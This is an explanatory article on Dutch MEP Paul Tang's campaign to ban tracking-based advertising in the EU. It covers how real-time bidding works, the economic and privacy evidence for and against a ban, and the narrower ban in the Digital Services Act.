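# Paul Tang's campaign to ban surveillance advertising in the European Union

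## How tracking-based advertising works and who Paul Tang is

Paul Tang is a Dutch economist and Labour politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2024. He argued there that the European Union should ban advertising that companies target using data about people's behaviour. Campaigners call this surveillance advertising; a more neutral name is tracking-based advertising. In January 2021 Tang co-founded the Tracking-free Ads Coalition, an alliance of members of the European Parliament (MEPs). He also proposed a ban through amendments to the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on the duties of online services. The version that EU legislators agreed in April 2022 contains a much narrower ban.

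The main alternative to tracking-based advertising is contextual advertising, in which the advertiser chooses the page and knows little or nothing about the person reading it. Both methods can fill the same ad space on a website, often through the same software.

### From page load to advertisement

Suppose a woman in Utrecht looks at hiking boots in a web shop one evening. The next morning she opens a newspaper's report of a football match and sees an advertisement for hiking boots beside it.

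*Appendix G* to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) 2020 study of online advertising defined tracking as collecting and linking data on a user or device across several websites or apps, and then keeping, using or sharing it. The best-known tool is the cookie, a small text file that a website puts into the browser and that the browser sends back on later visits. An online shop may use its own cookie to remember a customer's basket. A third-party cookie belongs to another company, whose code the shop has placed on its pages. If a newspaper's site also carries that company's code, the company receives its cookie back there and learns that the same browser has visited both sites.

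Browsers send a cookie only to the domain that set it, so two companies cannot read each other's cookies. Adtech firms (the companies that run targeting, auctions and measurement between advertisers and publishers) get round this by matching their separate identifiers for the same browser. They can also recognise a device without cookies, by its combination of settings, by the advertising number that a phone's operating system assigns, or by an email address the user typed in when signing up. Even an IP address, which changes, stays with a British user for 18 days on average, according to research that the CMA cites.

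A company builds a profile around such an identifier, partly from what it has observed and partly from guesses and purchased data. The German consumer federation vzbv, which wants a ban on tracking for advertising, cites Oracle as a large example in *Perspectives for the Regulation of Personalised Advertising* (2025). Oracle, which left the advertising business in 2024, claimed to hold data on more than two billion internet users and could sort them into 50,000 segments, including smokers and expectant parents. The woman in Utrecht may now be in a segment for outdoor sports, even if she was shopping for her brother.

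When she clicks on the football report, software the newspaper uses creates a bid request, a message that offers the empty ad space and describes her. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, listed the usual contents in its *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019). Most requests include cookie and user identifiers, an IP address (sometimes shortened), location, language, device type and the user's audience segments. Some also include search queries, the site the user came from, or mouse movements.

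The request opens a round of real-time bidding, an automated auction for the right to show one person one advertisement. The CMA sets out the sequence in *Appendix M* to the same study:

1. The page sends a request for an advertisement to several supply-side platforms, which sell space on behalf of publishers. Each of them passes bid requests to many demand-side platforms, which buy on behalf of advertisers.
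2. Each demand-side platform compares the request with its customers' campaigns and works out a bid.
3. The supply-side platforms rank the bids by price and by any priorities the publisher has set, and send on the winner.
4. The newspaper's own ad server compares the winning bids with any deals it has made directly with advertisers, and decides which advertisement to show.

Google gives the duration as under 100 milliseconds.

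The auction exists because the same ad space is worth different amounts depending on who is looking. Before it, publishers sold most of their space in advance and offered the rest to one ad network after another at agreed prices. With real-time bidding, an advertiser can set a price for each viewer. The boot seller might bid €6 per thousand views for someone who looked at boots yesterday, while an insurer who knows nothing about her bids €2. The early exchanges typically ran second-price auctions, in which the boot seller would win and pay the insurer's €2 rate. This gives bidders a reason to bid what the view is worth to them, because a lower bid wouldn't reduce what they pay if they win, but could make them lose.

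The insurer has lost the auction, but it or its agent has still received the data. The ICO found that one visit to one website can expose a person's data to hundreds of organisations, and that the industry often relied on contracts to control what the recipients did with it. Recipients have not always honoured such contracts. As vzbv recounts, the US Federal Trade Commission took action in December 2024 against the data broker Mobilewalla, which it accused of storing data from auctions it had not won.

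Tracking continues after the advertisement appears. The boot seller wants to know whether the woman later bought anything, so it must link her view of the advertisement on the newspaper's page to a purchase somewhere else. The CMA stresses that advertisers use tracking for this kind of measurement as well as for targeting, which makes it harder to prohibit one without the other.

### How many bid requests

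Nobody publishes an official count. *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), estimates 197 billion broadcasts a day in Europe, or 376 per person, and 380 per person in the Netherlands. These broadcasts are messages about people, not advertisements shown to them, so a single advertisement may involve many broadcasts. Outsiders cannot check the numbers because ICCL based them on industry figures from a confidential source. ICCL considers them low because they leave out Facebook and Amazon. ICCL was also a party to the dispute, and when it released the report it listed cases in three European courts over real-time bidding (ICCL, 2022).

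A study that the Green group in the European Parliament commissioned gave a lower estimate while Parliament was still debating the DSA. McCann, Stronge and Jones (2021) estimated at least 84 billion bid requests a day for internet users in the EU, or 304 per person. The two figures don't fit together well, since they imply about 276 million people and the EU had some 447 million inhabitants. It is reasonable to conclude from both sources that there were hundreds of requests per person per day, but not to give a more exact number.

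### The same space without a profile

With contextual advertising, a sports broadcaster could fill the space beside the football report by asking for pages about football, in Dutch, perhaps limited to readers in the Netherlands. Everyone who opens such a page would see its advertisement, including the woman in Utrecht and her neighbour who has never looked at a hiking boot. According to the CMA's *Appendix G*, contextual advertising relies on the content and context of what the user is viewing now, whereas personalised advertising relies on knowledge about the individual, including past browsing and purchases.

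Online advertising started out this way. The first banner, which the telephone company AT&T placed on *Wired*'s website in 1994, appeared to everyone who visited the page. Search advertising still works largely on context, because the words someone types into Google are a good guide to what they want at that moment. However, McCann and colleagues note that Google also takes users' characteristics into account.

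Contextual advertising can be sold by automated auction, without going back to telephone sales and fixed price lists. According to the CMA, automated buying means that the buyer decides on each view in real time, with information about the page and "often about the internet user". Since information about the user is not always included, an auction can run on the page's topic, its language and a rough region. A ban on tracking-based advertising would therefore not have to ban auctions.

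The boundary blurs in practice. The standard lists of topics that publishers attach to pages include heart disease, mental health and politics. Companies told the ICO that, in some cases, these labels serve only to keep advertisements off unsuitable pages. The ICO replied that the industry's own documents also mention targeting, and that the purpose was not decisive anyway. When a label such as "mental health" is sent in the same message as a cookie identifier, it becomes information about a reader as well as the page.

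### Platforms and the open auction

The newspaper needs this chain of intermediaries because it is too small to build its own advertising system. Large social media platforms, by contrast, sell space on their services through their own systems, which the advertising industry calls walled gardens. An advertiser on Facebook tells Facebook what sort of people it wants to reach, but does not receive a bid request about each of them.

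The large platforms share little of their own data but collect more from other companies' sites and apps. Facebook gathered data from its users' activity on its own service and from their visits to other websites and apps that used its advertising technology, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explained in *The end of consent-less tracking by online platforms in the EU?*. The CMA found that Google and Facebook had the most widespread trackers on other companies' sites and apps. It suggested that more tracking improves targeting, which attracts more publishers and advertisers to the two companies' tools, which in turn leads to more tracking.

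Google sells advertising on its own search engine and on YouTube, and it also runs exchanges and other software at every stage of the open auction. ICCL attributed 21 percent of the broadcasts in Europe to Google, more than to any other company, and counted 1,058 firms that could receive data from it there. Advertising is the core business of both Google and Facebook. McCann and colleagues put its share of revenue at almost 84 percent for Google's parent, Alphabet, and above 98 percent for Facebook.

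A ban on broadcasting personal data would affect the open auction, where newspapers sell advertising space, but leave Facebook's internal targeting largely intact. To cover both, the ban has to apply to the use of personal data to choose advertisements, wherever the data is held.

### What the law already required, and how the EU makes a new one

EU law already restricted tracking when Tang's campaign began. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, forbids companies to process personal data without a legal basis. For advertising, the realistic options were the user's consent and the company's "legitimate interest", which applies only where the person's own rights do not outweigh it. The ICO concluded in 2019 that legitimate interest had little room in real-time bidding, that advertising cookies needed prior consent under separate rules, and that special-category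 data, such as data on health or religion, needed explicit consent. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that financing Facebook through personalised advertising could not justify the processing at issue as a legitimate interest, a ruling summarised in SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find … that the GDPR has been infringed*. The court's press release *Online veiling van persoonsgegevens voor reclamedoeleinden* (March 2024) stated that companies must obtain consent before they show advertisements targeted through real-time bidding. That case concerned the system behind many consent pop-ups, which the trade association IAB Europe had designed to bring the auctions into line with the GDPR. For years many companies applied the consent requirement loosely. Valid consent still makes the processing lawful, but under a full ban it no longer would.

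An EU law such as the DSA starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. In Parliament, the proposal goes to a committee, where one MEP, the rapporteur, leads the work and others propose amendments. All MEPs then vote in plenary. That vote sets only Parliament's negotiating position, because the governments of the 27 member states, meeting in the Council, adopt their own. Negotiators for the two sides work out a compromise with the Commission's help, and both Parliament and the Council must approve it. The two positions can differ widely. When The Markup, an American news site, reported on the DSA in February 2022, MEPs had just voted for several restrictions on targeting, while the governments wanted only more transparency about it.

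### Tang's work before the campaign

Tang received his doctorate in economics in March 2001 for his thesis *Essays on economic growth and imperfect markets*, according to the University of Amsterdam's record *P.J.G. Tang, 1967*. From 1995 to 2005 he worked at the Dutch planning bureau, which analyses economic policy for the government, and then at the Ministry of Economic Affairs. He sat in the national parliament from 2007 to 2010 and was Labour's finance spokesman there during the banking crisis. He became an MEP in July 2014. His term ran to July 2024, but EU Monitor's *Dr. P.J.G. (Paul) Tang* dates the end of his membership to 30 May, the day he joined the executive of the city of Almere as first deputy mayor. The Municipality of Almere's *Municipal executive* still lists him as responsible for housing and spatial development, but now lists a colleague as first deputy mayor.

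For most of his time in Brussels, he worked mainly on tax. In 2015 he sat on a special committee investigating multinationals' tax deals with European governments. That May he proposed on Dutch television that countries tax the money flowing to tax havens, as Meijer reported in *Snij belastingparadijzen de pas af* (2015). From late 2016 he was rapporteur on a common European corporate tax base.

This work extended to the large platforms through the digital services tax. In 2018 the Commission proposed a 3 percent levy on certain digital revenues, including revenue from advertising targeted at a platform's users. Tang was Parliament's rapporteur, and MEPs adopted his report by a large majority that December. The vote had little effect because Parliament only gives an opinion on tax, while every government has a veto. In March 2019 the finance ministers shelved the plan to wait for an international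 agreement. A month later Tang and Henk Nijboer, a Labour member of the Dutch parliament, presented a national version.

In September 2020 he became chair of Parliament's new subcommittee on tax matters. He promised a "tough fight" to make huge corporations and the very rich contribute more fairly, according to the European Parliament's announcement *Paul Tang elected as chairperson of the new subcommittee on tax matters*. He had already begun working on platform rules that year, as one of the rapporteurs on a report setting out what Parliament wanted from the coming DSA. His work on tax and platforms overlapped, but the attempt to tax advertising revenue came first. The digital services tax would have taken a share of what platforms earned from targeted advertising without restricting the targeting. From 2021, Tang sought to ban the targeting itself, under a procedure that gave Parliament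 an equal say with the governments and allowed no single government to block the outcome.

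## The economic case for a ban and the industry's answer

Tang made his economic case in two articles for the *Progressive Post*, the magazine of the social democratic think tank FEPS. The first, *Biting through*, appeared in December 2020, just after the Commission had proposed the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a companion law on the market power of the largest platforms. Tang complained that the proposals left the business of hoarding data and selling personalised advertising untouched. About a year later, *How lawmakers abandoned local newspapers and killed media plurality* applied the argument to the press.

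### Tang's argument

The argument starts with the amount of data that Google and Facebook hold about people. No publisher has as much, so none can compete fairly for advertisers who want such data.

Publishers also let the trackers onto their own pages. Tang counted 159 tracking requests on a single visit to *The Guardian*'s website, most of them leading to Google and Facebook. A newspaper used to be the only place where an advertiser could be sure of reaching its readers. Trackers let other companies recognise those readers elsewhere, so the advertiser can reach them on a cheaper site. ICCL's *Sustainable without surveillance* (2021) gives an invented example in which a newspaper earns €1 for showing a reader an advertisement, and a disreputable site later earns one cent for showing the same reader another.

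According to Tang, Google and Facebook, as intermediaries, keep 50 to 70 cents of every euro advertisers spend. Advertisers also lose because fake websites and accounts took $45 billion in one year, and only the owners of the data can check whether an advertisement worked. Tang accused the two companies of exaggerating their results, and pointed to Procter & Gamble and eBay, which stopped spending on digital advertisements and noticed no effect on sales.

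Tang argues that publishers keep using tracking, even though it is a bad deal for them, because they are trapped. They have handed over their customers' data and rely on the companies' tools and staff, and a publisher that left would make an enemy of its former ally. He concluded that "limiting the use of personal data for advertising" was the only way to make competition possible.

This conclusion also depends on the claims that publishers would earn more without tracking, or at least not much less, and that milder remedies would fail. Tang supported the first claim mainly with figures, several of which are wrong.

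### Where the figures come from

Tang wrote that newspaper publishers had 93 percent of all advertising in 2003 and 8.34 percent in 2020. The first number cannot be right, since television, radio and billboards also carried advertising in 2003. It probably comes from a study of 16 Western European countries that Google commissioned from the consultancy Accenture. According to Google's *What really happened to newspaper revenue*, newspapers collected 93 percent of *classified* advertising in 2003 and 32 percent in 2019. Tang gave no source for the 8.34 percent. If it is a share of all advertising, it cannot be compared with the 93 percent.

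Newspaper revenue fell by €16.2 billion between 2003 and 2019, according to a summary of Accenture's findings by EIMP (2021), a publishers' association. Lost classifieds made up 44 percent of the fall, as notices for homes, jobs and cars moved to specialised websites. Ordinary display advertising in newspapers fell from €13.8 billion to €8 billion, roughly another third of the total loss. Google concludes that online advertising did not grow at newspapers' expense. Google has an interest in that conclusion, and the loss of display advertising may partly support Tang's explanation. But a ban on tracking would not bring back the classifieds, because people looking for a flat use property sites for their listings.

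Tang's best-known example is Ster, which sells advertising space for the Dutch national broadcaster, NPO. Tang mistakenly called Ster itself the broadcaster. From May 2018, NPO explicitly asked visitors to its sites whether they wanted personalised advertising, and only one in ten agreed. On 1 January 2020 Ster stopped using advertising cookies. It sold space by subject instead, analysing subtitles to work out what each programme was about. Tang wrote that advertising revenue rose by 149 percent.

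The rise was almost certainly 49 percent. ICCL, which also reported an increase of 149 percent, printed a chart with quarterly values of 149, 128, 127 and 107 percent. Ster's *A future without advertising cookies?* reports that online turnover grew by 50 percent compared with the first quarter of 2019. *New data shows publisher revenue impact of cutting 3rd party trackers*, published by Brave, which makes a privacy browser, reports monthly increases of 61, 76 and 18 percent for January to March 2020, an average of 52 percent. These figures are consistent if 149 means 149 percent of the previous year's revenue, which would mean that revenue grew by 49 percent in the best quarter and 7 percent in the worst.

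Even so, this was a strong result for a year in which the pandemic hit advertising budgets, though it is less clear that dropping tracking caused it. Nine in ten visitors had already refused tracking, so Ster stopped tracking only the remaining tenth. According to Brave's *lessons for growing publisher revenue by removing 3rd party tracking*, the number of ad views sold in the first half of 2020 rose by 80 percent or more on 13 of 15 NPO sites. Revenue grew by about 36 percent on average from January to May, so Ster seems to have sold many more views but earned less for each. A plausible explanation is that the new contextual system helped it sell ads shown to people who had refused cookies. Other publishers could do the same while still tracking the people who consent.

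Ster also compared campaigns shown to visitors who had accepted cookies with the same campaigns shown to visitors who had refused them. For display advertisements from four brands, including American Express, it found no major differences in clicks or in what people did afterwards. With video advertisements, visitors who had accepted cookies clicked more often, while those who had refused were more likely to watch to the end. However, because visitors chose whether to accept cookies, the two groups may differ in ways that hide the effect of targeting.

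Tang also wrote that a Norwegian news publishing group earned 391 percent more by using contextual advertising instead of tracking, but ICCL's notes on method show that the figure compares prices, not total earnings. The data came from Kobler, which offers contextual advertising on its page *Ads that perform when the topic already has attention*. ICCL compared the average price in auctions that Kobler won with the average price that the same sites received in the open auction on the same day. Kobler chooses which articles to bid on and wins only when it bids enough, so its average may be high even if contextual space is worth less in general. The effect on a publisher's total earnings also depends on how much space Kobler bought. A publisher that sold one view in twenty at 391 percent above the usual price would earn about 20 percent more overall.

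### What is left for the publisher

Tang's figure of 50 to 70 cents is closer to the evidence, although he blamed too few companies. ICCL collected seven estimates of the share that never reaches the publisher, the lowest of which was the CMA's 35 percent. The highest, 70 percent, came from *The Guardian*, which bought space on its own website in 2016 and received 30 pence of each pound it spent. These estimates cover all the intermediaries between advertiser and publisher, not only Google and Facebook. In *The Great (Pay)Wall of Europe*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes a ban, Castro says that Google pays about two thirds of its revenue from personalised advertisements to the websites that show them. Castro's figure and the ICCL estimates can both be true, because several companies may take a share of the same euro.

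Fees matter because a lower price can leave the publisher with more money, as in this illustration with invented prices:

| Illustration | Advertiser pays per thousand views | Intermediaries take | Publisher receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked | €2.00 | 60% | €0.80 |
| Contextual | €1.00 | 15% | €0.85 |
| Tracked, lower fees | €2.00 | 35% | €1.30 |

If intermediaries take 60 percent of the price of tracked advertising and 15 percent of the price of contextual advertising, the publisher breaks even when contextual space sells for 47 percent of the tracked price (0.40 divided by 0.85). If intermediaries take only 35 percent of the tracked price, as the CMA estimated, contextual space has to sell for 76 percent of it. The 15 percent fee isn't guaranteed. If the publisher sells contextual space through the same auctions and pays the same fees as for tracked advertising, its income falls by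 half when the price does.

### What tracking is worth

Tang also cited researchers from the universities of Minnesota and California, who he said had found that the financial benefits of tracking were greatly exaggerated. He probably meant Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti's *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues* (2019), although Acquisti worked at Carnegie Mellon. They compared what a large media company earned from visitors with and without a cookie, using millions of advertisements sold across its websites in one week. To adjust for differences between the two groups, they combined a model of who has a cookie with a model of what advertisements earn, a method that gives an unbiased estimate under certain conditions if either model is correct. They found that a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by about 4 percent, or $0.00008 per advertisement.

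The result supports Tang's claim that publishers gain little from tracking, but not his claim that contextual advertising yields "much better results", since tracked views still earned slightly more.

In theory, the publisher's gain might be small. In the earlier example of a second-price auction, the boot seller bid €6 for the woman in Utrecht and paid the insurer's bid of €2. If the boot seller had known nothing about her and bid €3, the newspaper would still have received €2, so the boot seller kept the benefit of the knowledge. Precise targeting can lower prices, because fewer advertisers compete for each narrow group. It can also raise them when several advertisers want the same person, so theory alone cannot establish whether the publisher's gain is small.

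Google's own experiment produced a very different result. In *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue*, Ravichandran and Korula (2019), both Google employees, switched off personalised data for a small random group of users over 96 days. Among the 500 largest publishers using Google's system, average revenue from these users was 52 percent lower than from the control group. For news publishers it was 62 percent lower. They pointed out that Marotta and colleagues had studied only one publisher, and that some of that study's control variables might themselves depend on cookies.

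Google has an interest in the answer, but a randomized experiment across 500 publishers is stronger evidence than a week of records from one company. Most other comparisons also found large gaps. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) puts the price difference in industry experiments at 21 to 70 percent, though it describes the academic research as inconclusive. Publishers probably now earn considerably more from a tracked view than from an untracked one. This is limited evidence of what a ban would do, because advertisers in these experiments could still find tracked users elsewhere.

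### The industry's answer

Several trade groups published replies to the proposed restrictions. The replies below answer a position Tang shared with other MEPs, but none of them mentions him.

In Janssen's *Personal ads crucial for SMEs and other small organizations*, the Dutch marketing association DDMA argued that small businesses and charities have little money for advertising and no realistic alternative way to reach likely customers and donors. Townsend Feehan made the same case for the trade association IAB Europe in NE Global's *A ban on targeted advertising would be an own goal*, using the example of a small Italian vineyard looking for buyers across Europe. A better example would be a company whose customers do not read about any particular subject, since the vineyard could advertise next to articles about wine. Marotta and colleagues, who found little benefit for publishers, also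 noted that many earlier studies had found targeting effective for advertisers. Tang's examples of Procter & Gamble and eBay don't refute this, because cutting digital advertising in general shows little about the effect of tracking.

Castro's main warning was that European websites and apps would show more advertisements or start charging, because untargeted advertisements bring in 50 to 70 percent less revenue. He argued that fees would hit students, pensioners and people on low wages hardest and divide Europe into digital haves and have-nots. He also expected job losses, and mentioned Facebook's plan to hire 10,000 people in the EU over five years. Feehan added that 68 percent of European internet users said they would never pay for news online, and that behavioural targeting already accounted for over two thirds of digital advertising revenue in Europe. That share does not show how much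 revenue a ban would eliminate, because advertisers could spend part of the money on contextual advertising instead.

The technology trade association CCIA argued in the Disruptive Competition Project's *A De-facto European Ban on Targeted Ads Could Pollute Your News Feed* that advertisements would become less relevant to users and more expensive for businesses. A football fan who had never played tennis, for example, would see advertisements for rackets. CCIA was writing about a separate EU law on political advertising, but its argument applied to targeting in general. Google's experiment offers some support for it, since users clicked to close non-personalised advertisements 21 percent more often than personalised ones. However, contextual advertisers would not have to place advertisements at random, and could show the rackets beside a report on Wimbledon.

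Opposition from publishers was more awkward for Tang, because he presented them as the main victims. In October 2020 Parliament backed a report by the German MEP Tiemo Wölken that called for phasing out personalised advertising. The European Publishers Council (EPC) joined other press and advertising organisations in objecting. It shared some of Wölken's privacy concerns but warned that his "blunt approach" could harm news media that depend on advertising (EPC 2020). Tang could reply that a trapped industry would object, but the EPC was willing to confront Google by other means, as one of three complainants in the competition case that led to the European Commission's decision on the company's adtech business, *Google* (2025).

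Not all publishers agreed. *Surveillance advertising isn’t just problematic, it eats publisher profits* (2021), from Digital Content Next, another trade body for publishers, urged publishers to rethink their involvement in tracking. It relied on the same Dutch and Norwegian figures as Tang.

### One website or every website

The Dutch technology site Tweakers dropped third-party tracking, as Tang recommended, but had to give up after about eighteen months. It announced in February 2024 that it would bring tracking back. Before the switch, most of the advertisers it consulted had responded positively. Veerkamp (2024), in *Tweakers stopt met trackingvrije advertenties*, quotes the editor-in-chief, Wout Funnekotter, as saying that the number of advertisers then fell sharply and that most of those who stayed cut their budgets. The site lost a significant part of its advertising income over two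 years, with the largest loss in 2023, though income from its price comparison service made up for some of it. Tweakers moved to the advertising system of its parent company, DPG Media, where users can still refuse tracking.

This is good evidence that a publisher can lose money by giving up tracking while other sites keep it, but it doesn't show what would happen under a ban. An advertiser who wanted to follow people interested in laptops could leave Tweakers and find the same people on a site that still tracked them. A ban covering every site would remove that option, and an advertisement beside a laptop review might then be the best choice left. Advertisers could still move some of the money to television or search engines, or not spend it.

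The same objection applies to Ster's success. As the first Dutch sales house to stop using advertising cookies, it may have attracted advertisers who wanted to try the idea or avoid legal trouble, and a general ban would remove that advantage.

Kircher and colleagues studied a larger change, Apple's move in September 2020 to start blocking third-party cookies in all iPhone browsers. They randomly sampled 100,000 advertising views a month from January 2020 to October 2021, and compared iPhone users with Android users on many American websites. Revenue per view fell on iPhones but later recovered, and it rose for a time on desktop computers, where most people were still trackable. The study did not measure publishers' total revenue.

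The recovery offers supporters of a ban little reassurance, because the researchers attribute it to new methods of tracking, which a ban would also forbid. The rise on desktops probably happened because advertisers competed for the people they could still follow, and under a full ban there would be no such people. The study therefore shows that the industry can adapt to a partial restriction, but gives little indication of how it would cope with a complete one.

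The nearest comparison is children's content on YouTube, where the supply of videos fell considerably after targeted advertising to children stopped, according to earlier research cited by Kircher and colleagues. They explain that the restriction left no unprotected group for advertisers to turn to, no substitute technology and few other sources of income. Many newspapers can also sell subscriptions, so they might do better than the makers of those videos. Studies of the GDPR and of Apple's limits on tracking in apps found no clear drop in content, but both measures left many people trackable.

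A ban might also help Google in one respect. ICCL calculated that 85 percent of Google's advertising revenue comes from its own sites and apps. Since search advertising is largely contextual, much of it could continue without profiles. Facebook has no equally good substitute for profiles. A ban would weaken the data advantage that Tang described, but some advertising money might move to Google search rather than to local newspapers.

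### Whether a ban is the only remedy

The most recent official research largely supports Tang's description of the market. On 29 October 2026 the Commission published a 570-page study by the data rights agency AWO. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung* that advertisers spent €63 billion online in the EU in 2025, in a market dominated by Google and Meta. AWO cites an estimate that fraud may have consumed a quarter of EU advertising spending that year. It traces most of the harmful effects of online advertising to the market's dependence on personal data. The abstract of the European Commission's *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026) describes transparency improvements under the DMA as "piecemeal" and says that advertisers and publishers still can't make informed decisions about where to spend their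 resources.

AWO had reached similar conclusions in an earlier study for the Commission, which called the situation "unsustainable" and suggested banning large technology companies from collecting personal data for advertising, according to Meier (2023), in *EU Report Recommends Banning Big Tech from Collecting Data for Advertising*. IAPP's *EU policymakers have adtech in sight for future regulation* adds AWO's finding that publishers' combined revenues had stagnated while those of the platforms grew by double digits. It also notes that Google and Meta had recently lost market share to other large companies and specialised adtech firms, so Tang's word for the two, "duopoly", fits less well than it did. In its *comments on the preliminary findings of the AWO study on personalised advertising* (2025), the industry group CCIA Europe urged the Commission to avoid unnecessary regulatory burdens.

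Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues (2026) argue for a regulated market in personal data instead of a ban in *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. They agree with Tang that the large platforms keep almost all the value of people's data and give them no real choice, but argue that ending personalised advertising would destroy much of the benefit along with the harm. They compare a regulated data market with employment, in which workers give up some freedom of movement in return for pay, and the law limits hours and bans child labour rather than abolishing jobs.

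Under their proposal, a large platform would have to offer three versions of the same service:

- a free version that uses little personal data, which would be the default
- a version with more tracking, for which the user receives money or another benefit
- a paid version with no data collection and no advertisements

Regulators would prohibit trade in sensitive data and check that platforms presented the choices neutrally. The free default would let users refuse tracking without losing the service, so the platform would have to offer them something in return for more data. If people asked for more than their data was worth to advertisers, tracking would stop without a ban.

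Tang wanted to take the data advantage away from Google and Facebook, whereas Heidhues and colleagues propose letting rivals buy data too, since the incumbents already have so much of it. They acknowledge that nobody knows what prices people would accept, and that a small website which someone visits only once could not run such a market by itself. It would need shared infrastructure that does not yet exist. Many of the local newspapers that Tang wanted to protect would be in that position.

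## The privacy and democratic case, and the ban as drafted

Tang also objected to tracking because of what it does to privacy and democracy. He set out his reasons in June 2020, half a year before the Commission proposed the DSA, in amendments to a draft resolution before Parliament's civil liberties committee. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's work, lists them as *12 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/2022(INI)*. They contain three main claims:

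- Companies can infer very intimate facts from harmless-looking data, especially once they merge it with other data.
- Sensational and polarising content keeps people looking at the screen, which gives a platform more data for its profiles, more advertising time and more profit.
- Political campaigns can use profiles to manipulate voters on a large scale, which undermines democracy.

Tang wanted the Commission to phase out personalised advertising, starting with advertising to minors. The evidence for his privacy claim is much stronger than for his other two claims.

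### What the data reveals

The privacy claim holds if companies can learn things about people that those people never told them. According to vzbv, a data broker gave German journalists 3.6 billion location points from mobile phones as a free sample in 2024. The points were labelled with the phones' advertising IDs instead of names. Together, they traced people from their homes to their workplaces, and some of them to addiction clinics, psychiatric hospitals and prisons. The journalists could also pick out people who worked at sites of the German foreign intelligence service.

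A second sample came from real-time bidding and covered about 40,000 apps on a single day. One person whose movements it contained belonged to a group that protests against the far right, and did not want the far right to know where they lived. *De prijs van gratis internet* (Das, Wals and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Dutch research institute Rathenau Instituut, mentions a conservative group that bought data from the dating app Grindr to find out which priests might be gay.

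Tang wrote that such inferences reach "a very high level of accuracy". His claim is fair for location data, but less certain for the labels adtech companies attach to people. Journalists found more than 650,000 segments at the ad exchange Xandr, including "eating disorder" and "opiate addiction". The list proves that companies trade in such labels, but not that the people labelled have those conditions.

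Even the advertisements a person sees can reveal part of the profile. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen (2025) used language models to analyse 435,000 advertisement views by 891 Facebook users. The models inferred the users' party preference, employment status and education more accurately than estimates from census data did.

### Outrage and advertising revenue

Tang's claim about polarising content is true only if such content holds attention better than other content, platforms favour it for that reason, and it does harm. It justifies a ban on tracking only if platforms' profit from such content also depends on tracking and not just on advertising.

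There is good evidence that toxic posts attract engagement, including a field experiment cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It is less clear that feeds make people more hostile to their political opponents. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on polarisation.

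*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with almost 5,000 American users of X in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. Their feelings about the two parties did not change significantly. Moving other people off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is partly because users keep following activist accounts the algorithm showed them. If so, the Meta study could have missed an influence that began before the study started.

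Stray and colleagues tested whether platforms would lose users' attention if their feeds were less divisive, as Tang's account implies. For six months around the 2024 US election, they used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some of the 9,386 participants kept their normal feeds, while others saw changes such as more posts that appealed to both parties or came from credible news sources. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that changed its own ranking might see larger effects. Still, these figures don't suggest that platforms have to give up profit to make their feeds less divisive.

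A ban on tracked advertisements would probably not stop feeds that reward outrage. A platform that sold only contextual advertising would still earn more the longer people stayed, because it could show them more advertisements. It could also keep using profiles to rank posts, since Tang's ban covered only advertising. The ban would remove screen time's added value as a source of advertising data. But *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) links polarisation in its experiments to feeds that combine personalised ranking with rewards for engagement, and a platform could run such a feed without tracked advertisements.

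Tang dealt with feeds separately. *99 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/0361(COD)*, Parltrack's list of his proposals for the DSA, includes one that would have made a feed without profiling the default on online platforms. This would have come closer to addressing the problem, although such a feed can still put the angriest discussion at the top for everyone.

Janssen of the marketing association DDMA had a point when she wrote that spreading misinformation and showing people relevant advertisements are completely different things. Removing a tracking-based advertisement for hiking boots does not remove the false story next to it. But this does not rebut the privacy claim, because choosing the advertisement takes the same data whatever appears beside it.

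### Political microtargeting

Online political microtargeting is a form of tracking-based advertising, according to *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025). A party might show families a message about family aid and students one about student benefits. Each group may want to know what the party offers it, so this isn't necessarily manipulation. Tang's claim requires evidence that targeted messages change how people vote by exploiting their weaknesses rather than informing them.

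The largest experiment detected no such effect. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the six weeks before the 2020 US election. They removed all political advertisements from the feeds of some participants. For another group on Facebook, they removed only those that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. These advertisements made up 62 percent of the total. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

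Most presidential advertisements in the study went to the party's supporters, and 46 percent asked for donations, so many were not meant to change anyone's mind. Allcott and colleagues warn that advertising may have larger effects earlier in a campaign, or in less polarised elections that get less coverage, which could include many European elections.

In other experiments, Ben Tappin and colleagues found that targeted messages on political issues performed up to 70 percent better than the best untargeted message, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024). But one of the researchers, David Rand, told MIT News that targeting on a single attribute worked as well as targeting on several. If that attribute is political leaning, a campaign could get part of the benefit without profiles by advertising on websites its supporters read.

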